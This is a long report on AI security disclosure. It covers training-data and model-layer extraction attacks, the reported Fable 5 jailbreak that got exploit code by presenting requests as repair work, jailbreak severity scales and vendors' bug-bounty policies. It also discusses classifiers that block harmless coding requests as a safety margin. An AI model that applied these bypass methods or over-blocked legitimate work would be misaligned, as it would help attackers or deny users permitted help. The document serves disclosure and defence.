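Two months later, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), security researchers at the file-storage company Dropbox, found another exploit. *Bye Bye Bye* describes how a small variation on the blocked prompts got past the filter and made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output training data. The examples came from a software manual and the Book of Genesis, so they showed that the models could still leak training data, but not that they had leaked private data. The researchers report that OpenAI confirmed the findings as vulnerabilities, although NVIDIA would regard the same leak as expected behaviour.

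OpenAI widened its filter, and researchers again found ways around it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training. The researchers used them to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other products.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then extracted long stretches of books from four companies' hosted models. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, or 4.0% of the book. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies, and most of the team's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

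The later results show that two more years of refusal training and filters had not ended this type of weakness. They can't show whether OpenAI ever removed the original passages, because these newer models do not have the weights that ChatGPT used in 2023. To remove the weakness, a developer would have to change the training itself. The obvious change, removing duplicate documents from the training data, may not be enough, because Nasr and colleagues found that models trained this way still memorised nearly as much.

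### One layer of a model through its interface

The second disclosure concerned the model itself rather than its training data. Providers often keep even a model's size secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width of several OpenAI models and, for some of them, nearly the whole last layer.

Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix W, the last layer:

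scores = W × internal numbers.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the model's width, *h*, is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of at most *h* basic patterns. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists from different prompts can count the patterns to find *h*. The lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

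The researchers knew of no provider that showed users the complete list of token scores. But OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could combine these two features to work out the full list.

They first tested the method on six open models, whose true widths are public. Five results were correct or off by one. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. They then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every width. Extracting the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20.

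The paper is inconsistent about whether the team extracted the full layer from the other models. According to the text, the extraction worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on three of them, to protect the weights. The table is more plausible, because the paper gives only an estimated cost for extracting the full layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The attack did little practical harm. It recovered only one layer, a minor part of the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to a second layer. They considered the result important because nobody had extracted precise information about a deployed model in this way before.

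### Repair and secrecy in the second case

According to the team's post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the idea dates to 2020. The researchers realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that were not. After 90 days Google changed its interface, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper appeared later that month.

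Both companies limited requests that used the two options together. The attack remained possible but became much more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both options gave an attacker about a tenfold advantage. Anthropic had never let users adjust scores, so its models were not exposed to this attack.

This comparison suggests that the weakness was at the provider level. Most language models have a last layer of this shape, which is harmless if the interface reveals too little to reconstruct the scores. The repair was therefore at the same level as the weakness, unlike OpenAI's filter for memorised text. A provider could also have repaired the weakness in the model. The team suggested, among other things, padding the last layer with extra dimensions so that it looks wider than it is.

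Closing this route did not stop output probabilities from revealing other information. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 probabilities from a single request were enough to tell which number format GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 used for their scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top scores available through a standard interface can reveal details unrelated to the user's query. Neither attack recovers the last layer, but any provider that shows probabilities has to expect more leaks of this kind.

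The team deleted the data it had extracted and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did publish the widths of three older models that OpenAI had already retired. Withholding the GPT-3.5 Turbo width achieved little, because another group, which was not bound by the team's agreement with OpenAI, had found the same leak independently. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of about 4096 for that model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

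### Does a 90-day embargo suit models?

Ahmed and colleagues trace the 90-day period to Project Zero, the Google team that finds software vulnerabilities. The four disclosures to hosted providers show how the period has worked for models.

| Disclosure | Provider told | State of the repair | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | Prompt filter in place by publication | 28 November 2023 |
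| Carlini and colleagues | December 2023 | Google changed its interface after 90 days, OpenAI on 3 March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Breitenbach and Wood | 24 January 2024 | Wider filter in place by 29 January | 19 March 2024 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 9 September 2025 | Extraction still worked on some systems on 9 December | January 2026 |

Ninety days is generous for a prompt filter. OpenAI needed at most five days to block the Dropbox variation, and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI had asked for 90 days but let the researchers publish after 55. An interface change can reasonably take longer, since customers may have built products on the option the provider wants to restrict.

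Waiting also had drawbacks in the two main cases. In early August 2023, before OpenAI received the first report, other people posted the strange ChatGPT behaviour online without realising that the text was training data. The trick was therefore already public, and the embargo hid only its significance. In the other case, Finlayson's group was working on the interface leak while Carlini's was keeping it quiet. Two cases prove little, but they support CERT/CC's warning that a second researcher may find the same fault.

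Ninety days is probably too short to fix the memorisation itself, and a longer embargo would not help much. A provider would need to train a new model, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the new one to be free of the problem. Retiring the old model may be the most effective remedy. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in late November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, although they do not claim that their report was the reason. Researchers could wait indefinitely for a complete repair, so it makes more sense to base the embargo on the time needed to block the known route to the memorised text, and to state at publication that the text is still in the model.

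Released weights are a harder case because the developer can't put a filter in front of copies that other people run. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes a new attack on chat versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 that recovered exact training text in 2.8% to 6.0% of attempts, compared with less than about 1.5% for older attacks. The attack included some further training of the model, which anyone with the weights can do.

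People who run a model themselves also control the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) uses those markers to recover examples from a model's later training, and limits its claim to open models for this reason. A hosted provider can refuse input that contains them, as OpenAI did with one marker that Nasr's team discusses.

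The developer therefore can't use an embargo on a flaw in released weights to make the usual repair, but can use it to warn the larger companies that host the model and to prepare a filter for everyone else. After that, secrecy mainly harms the people who run their own copies, because they have to defend themselves and can't do so against a flaw they haven't heard of.

Breitenbach and Wood wrote that their attack also worked on many popular open models and that organisations hosting such models would need their own defences. They released the script that searches for working prompts, but only announced plans to release Dropbox's detector. OpenAI's customers already had a filter by then, but publishing the detector first would have been better for organisations that ran open models.

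## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the severity scale that followed

In the 2023 and 2024 disclosures, researchers gave OpenAI and Google about 90 days to respond. In June 2026, a report about Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached the US government two days after the model's release, and by the next night Anthropic had switched the model off. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the reported weakness was, and the industry had no common severity scale. Anthropic and several partners then began drafting one.

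### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

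Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would identify vulnerabilities if they presented the request as ordinary repair work. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

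Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White House. Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Anthropic heard of the weakness before the government did, as coordinated disclosure would normally require. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

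Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says a formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no specific details either.

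The directive was an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

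On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### A dispute about safeguards

Amazon's report led to a dispute over whether Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. That ability comes from the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and Anthropic wanted it there because the Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities. If the safeguards did not block public access to it, the weakness was at the provider level, and Anthropic could fix it without retraining the model.

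The most detailed public account of the report supports this. It comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an older model, Opus, to look for security problems in the same code, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only by Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos share the same weights, so the safeguards probably caused the refusal.

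Anthropic called the finding a borderline case. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon technique bypassed only these extra blocks and gave access to routine defensive work.

That description fits the vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit code. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as "low-risk" and expects to allow many such requests. It classes exploit development as "high-risk", with no exception for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code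 in its 30 June account.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence was that weaker models could do the same. It reports that many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to the June statement, other public models found the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

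If these results are right, the reported outputs gave attackers almost nothing new. This comparison measures how much a result adds to what attackers already have, while the control tests for attribution are used to find its cause. Both matter for a vulnerability report, because a safeguard can fail without increasing the risk to anyone.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. If a small model can find those vulnerabilities, finding them with the technique doesn't show whether it also gives access to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

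A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rates, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in fifty attempts.

### What outside experts found

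Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She concluded that defenders need to make requests like these every day, and that answering them was not a failure of the safeguards.

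As she argues, the outputs are useful for defence, but they can also help attackers. Kahn points out that a model must find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for ways in.

By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter is evidence of what experts thought about AI and hacking in general. The signatories' view is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. If Anthropic is right, a serious bypass of Fable 5 would matter more than the signatories suggested.

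The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before the controls ended, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be a striking concession from part of the Commerce Department, but the account is Anthropic's and includes no figures. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a public statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

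The least favourable evidence came from the UK's AISI. CNAS, citing the safety document Anthropic published with Fable 5, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, so AISI had made only partial progress towards one. Fable 5 still held up better than GPT-5.5, for which AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours in April.

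Fable 5 also did well in a later test by the non-profit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes running 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques on each of four models. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. It found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

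FAR.AI published these results on 29 July, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and describes its own standard as a minimum. The results therefore don't show how Fable 5 would have done in June, or against an expert team with new methods. They also concern universal jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic described Amazon's jailbreak as narrow.

### The case for the government's decision

The government did not publish its reasons for the suspension, and officials mostly spoke to the press anonymously, so outsiders have to reconstruct them. The government also doesn't plan to publish its framework for assessing the cyber risks of new models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

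On 12 June, an official could have made a strong case for a pause. Anthropic said the underlying model was better at hacking than almost any human, and it relied on safeguards to make the model fit for public use. A company the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had got past those safeguards within two days by making a simple change to the request. Nobody had shown that the technique would work only on minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to find out whether it did, and attackers could have used the model in the meantime. A pause could also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

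This argument also explains why the comparison with weaker models did not persuade officials. They were worried about what Fable 5 might do next, and one told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The argument supports a short pause for Fable 5 better than it supports the directive. An American attacker could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose few users were trusted defenders and did not need to get past Fable 5's safeguards. And the government made a quick repair harder by giving Anthropic no written details.

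Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a political opponent, and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have worsened the dispute. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered.

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute, and it supplied or relayed most of the evidence in its own favour. AISI's results deserve more trust than the other evidence it relayed, because they go against the company's interest. On balance, the outputs in Amazon's report look minor, but how far the technique could have gone is still unknown.

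### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic responded to the report with a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is notified.

According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The new classifier therefore does little to stop someone who wants only what Amazon's researchers obtained. The classifier is more useful if the technique could also have been used to find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 can't, which is what would have justified the government's concern.

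The 99% applies to one technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it. After OpenAI blocked the prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce its training data, researchers at Dropbox got past the filter by changing the prompts slightly.

A block rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say how much more often. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives an example from outside coding. The newsletter's author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

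Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right that blocking it would have a downside.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued in June that every provider's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, and that having to withdraw a model for each one would halt new releases across the industry. Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The existence of a jailbreak alone is therefore a poor reason to withdraw a model. Companies and governments need to know how much harm the jailbreak could do and how hard it is to use.

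On 30 June Anthropic outlined a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, whose report had started the dispute, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A fuller draft followed in July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

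An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners, public attack tools or other models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
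| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

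Capability gain depends on how much the output adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the technique requires. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an expert in language models might need a week to make a jailbreak work, but it could then produce attacks that no human expert could write.

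The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities in a program, but only two are real. An attacker would still need expert knowledge to pick out those two, so the jailbreak would score lower than one that produced only the real ones.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level that assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response, the jailbreak can't be fixed in the near term, or it becomes much worse when combined with another.

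The floor should make it harder for a company to understate a weakness in its own product. But a company that scores its own jailbreaks also decides the capability gain score, and a score of zero ends the assessment. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors can raise a finding that stopped at zero.

Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic thus proposed a scale that gives the lowest level to the report that had cost it its newest models for nearly three weeks. This is a reason to examine the scale carefully, though the basic idea also has independent support. CNAS had published a proposal of its own four days before Anthropic's outline. It also has four axes:

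- "universality", or how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on;
- "depth", or whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long tasks by an agent;
- "unlocks", or how dangerous the output is, with low grades for abilities that are already available;
- "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

CNAS has no rule that one zero ends the scoring. It also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. In June this would have given both sides a comparison that did not come from Anthropic. Outside assessors would also help researchers. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many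 of these companies before release.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find it at different times.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. The capability gain is therefore high, because an attacker would learn of a way into a vast number of systems before defenders could close it. A technique that finds only this vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. An assessor could still raise the level, because a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's examples of an output that needs its own response.

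Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor stops there and records CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

The model does the same thing at both times. The level falls because defenders and attackers have better tools and information than they had in 2021.

### How the scale differs from CVSS

Log4Shell received a CVSS base score of 10.0 in 2021 and still has it. A CVSS base score describes a vulnerability in a product, whereas a CJS level describes how much a jailbreak would help an attacker at a particular time.

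| | CVSS base score | CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Harm | Damage to the vulnerable system and those connected to it | Help with attacks on any system |
| Existing tools | No effect | No gain over them means CJS-0 |
| Publication of the technique | No effect | Raises the score |
| Room for judgement | Assessors choose the entries, and a formula gives the score | Assessors choose the scores and can raise the resulting level |

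CVSS similarly scores a flaw 0 if it causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy it is to exploit. Amazon's researchers did not read or change anyone's data on Anthropic's servers, so CVSS would score their finding 0. Unlike CJS, CVSS cannot distinguish that finding from a universal jailbreak that helped criminals attack hospitals, which would also score 0 because Anthropic's own systems would again be unharmed.

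The CJS score for discoverability is harder to defend. Publication makes a jailbreak more urgent because more people can use it. But the low score for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential makes sense only if nobody else has found it. Carlini's team kept quiet about the leak in OpenAI's interface while another group was discovering it independently. The rule also lets a company blame the severity of its own product's flaw on a researcher who publishes it.

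Resilient Cyber warns that organisations have long misused CVSS by using the score alone to decide what to fix first. CISA has now replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. The CJS draft also leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach, which matters because the same technique is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

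The newsletter also favors having an independent body run the scale, because companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models will struggle to earn trust. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, which is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The author has a stake in that project as a founding member, but his point about trust is sound.

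Another existing score treats widespread weaknesses in almost the opposite way. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives its formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × average quality of the output).

A jailbreak that worked perfectly across every vendor, model and subject but produced only information already in public textbooks would score 10 on 0DIN's scale and zero on the CJS scale. 0DIN's score is useful for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, but it doesn't measure whether the output would help an attacker.

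### Can a critical jailbreak become harmless?

One objection to the Log4Shell example is that it seems wrong for a jailbreak to fall from critical to zero just because other tools have improved, if the safeguards still fail in the same way. A company might then leave the weakness in place and wait for its competitors to catch up.

The fall makes sense if the scale is meant to show how urgently to respond. A model that finds Log4Shell today gives an attacker nothing that a free scanner doesn't, and engineers should spend their time on jailbreaks that give attackers something new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly says that abilities considered advanced today may become commonplace in defence. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

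But a technique may still be dangerous even if one of its outputs scores zero. A technique that finds Log4Shell might also find an unknown vulnerability. Responsible researchers often test on known or planted vulnerabilities, as Amazon's did, to avoid creating new dangers. If assessors score only the outputs in the report, these researchers will nearly always get a zero. Assessors should therefore try the technique on problems that weaker models can't solve before they conclude that it adds nothing.

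Small gains can also add up even when each one scores zero. Suppose that each new model helps attackers find 10% more serious vulnerabilities than the one before, and that assessors treat 10% as no real gain. After eight models, attackers would find more than twice as many (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), although every jailbreak would have scored zero. Assessors would see the increase if they compared each model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with current tools. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question.

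Other companies' products can also make the baseline fall short on safety. If a rival model is nearly as capable and costs $58 to jailbreak, an assessor could count its abilities as already available. A jailbreak of a better protected model would then score lower because the rival had weak safeguards. The lower score may accurately measure what the attacker gains, but it gives the industry less reason to improve its safeguards.

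A severity score can be revised, so a report should give the date of the assessment and the tools in the baseline. Others can then repeat the assessment as time passes or the tools change. The report should also record separately that the safeguard failed, so that the company still has a reason to repair it even when the present danger is small.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

After Anthropic published its July draft, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles it. Tom's Hardware notes the similarity in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* and reports that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the framework.

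The framework grades capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. The first two measure severity and the other two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other grades can move the rating. Capability gain gets a three if the jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Scope gets a three only if the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

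Two details answer some of the objections to Anthropic's draft, although the baseline still moves as other tools improve. The Forum says a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that companies can ignore it, and that they should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings. According to Tom's Hardware, the lowest grade for discovery also depends on whether an attacker would need a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure, not on whether the reporter keeps the technique secret.

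Anthropic already uses the measures from its July draft in its reward programme for cyber jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. Because Anthropic wrote the scale and is applying it to its own product, this is little evidence of whether independent assessors would reach the same levels. The Forum is taking comments on its version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

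## What AI companies accept, and what the law makes them report

A company can rate a jailbreak only if someone is able to report it. Many sellers of AI products have no channel for security reports, and most of the largest AI companies don't accept jailbreak reports through the channels they have. The law does little to fill this gap because most reporting duties begin only after an attack or serious harm.

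### A survey of 264 AI vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle vulnerability reports. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched company websites and bug bounty platforms and found 168 policies or contact pages. They recorded what each document accepted or excluded, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

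The study's main percentages are shares of very different totals:

| Finding | Percentage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| No public channel for reports | 36% | 96 of 264 vendors |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 18% | 48 of 264 vendors |
| Prompt injection accepted | 71% | 10 of 14 policy mentions of prompt injection |
| Jailbreaks accepted | 27% | 3 of 11 policy mentions of jailbreaks |

The last two figures therefore describe only a handful of companies. If one more policy accepted jailbreaks, the 27% would become 36%. Only about 4% of the 264 vendors expressly welcome reports of prompt injection, so the 71% doesn't apply to AI vendors as a whole. Others may accept such a report as an ordinary data leak. The study counts 115 "silent" vendors, which take security reports without mentioning AI.

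The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaks still fits a wider pattern. Vendors accepted unauthorised data access in all nine mentions and model extraction (copying a model or its parts through its interface) in nine of ten, but excluded hallucination (invented facts) in six of seven. So vendors mostly accept flaws that expose a customer's data or the vendor's own property, and a jailbreak usually exposes neither.

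Vendors' most common reasons for excluding AI flaws from their policies were that the flaws had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five vendors said the flaws could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not be patched. Reporters can partly answer the reproducibility objection by stating a success rate and the number of attempts.

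A researcher who finds a flaw in a well-known model has better prospects than these averages suggest. About half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors. Pay was not the main obstacle. Of 33 bounty programmes that published prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

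### Five companies compared

Several of the largest companies have changed their policies since the study ended. The entries below for Google, Meta and xAI rely on Piao and colleagues and on an essay about disclosure by Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS Research.

| Company | What the general bounties accept | Where a jailbreak goes | What the reporter may publish |
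|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, and in a separate safety bounty, prompt injection and harmful actions by agents | Private campaigns and a permanent biological bounty | Security flaws after a fix, on an agreed date; biological findings stay confidential |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | An email address, a biological bounty, or an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Security flaws and cyber jailbreaks on an agreed date; biological jailbreaks only with Anthropic's consent |
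| Google | Security flaws, including theft of a model, with a separate programme for abuse of its products | Feedback forms inside the product | – |
| Meta | Security flaws | No route in the bounty | – |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Security flaws | A safety email address | – |

The last column is blank for three companies because the programmes whose rules would fill it in don't cover jailbreaks. Every company that takes jailbreak reports decides for itself how serious they are.

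OpenAI has the broadest public programme. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty for reporting AI problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. A prompt injection qualifies if it hijacks a user's agent and works at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that would be useful to criminals. For example, an injection that works 20% of the time wouldn't qualify, but an attacker who tried it on ten users would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

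The same programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. OpenAI has been able to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products since at least November 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published a policy that also excludes jailbreaks, along with hallucinations and "policy bypasses". Under the policy, OpenAI will generally not reserve an identifier for a flaw on its own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier although customers had nothing to install, but a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one under OpenAI's policy.

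The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty also covers only infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to an address for model bugs, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address, for user safety. Reporters should probably write to both. According to the bounty policy, Anthropic is preparing a more complete fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, the kind of flaw that received CVE-2025-54795. Until that fix is ready, Anthropic will probably close many new reports of such flaws as duplicates.

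### Why Google keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty

Google's main reasons for the exclusion, in policy text quoted by Piao and colleagues, are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Gleave quotes a similar statement that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google therefore prefers the reporting tools built into its products.

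The first reason is true of Google's own systems but leaves out anyone harmed by what the user does with the answer.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute the second reason, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence so far partly supports each side. OpenAI blocked the Dropbox researchers' prompts within days, but those prompts were variations on ones it had already blocked. A provider can block a known jailbreak quickly even if it can never block them all, and that is enough reason to accept a report.

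A better argument for Google's position is that a programme rewarding every prompt that made a model misbehave would have an enormous number of reports to sort. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by offering their top rewards only for universal jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects, and Google could do the same.

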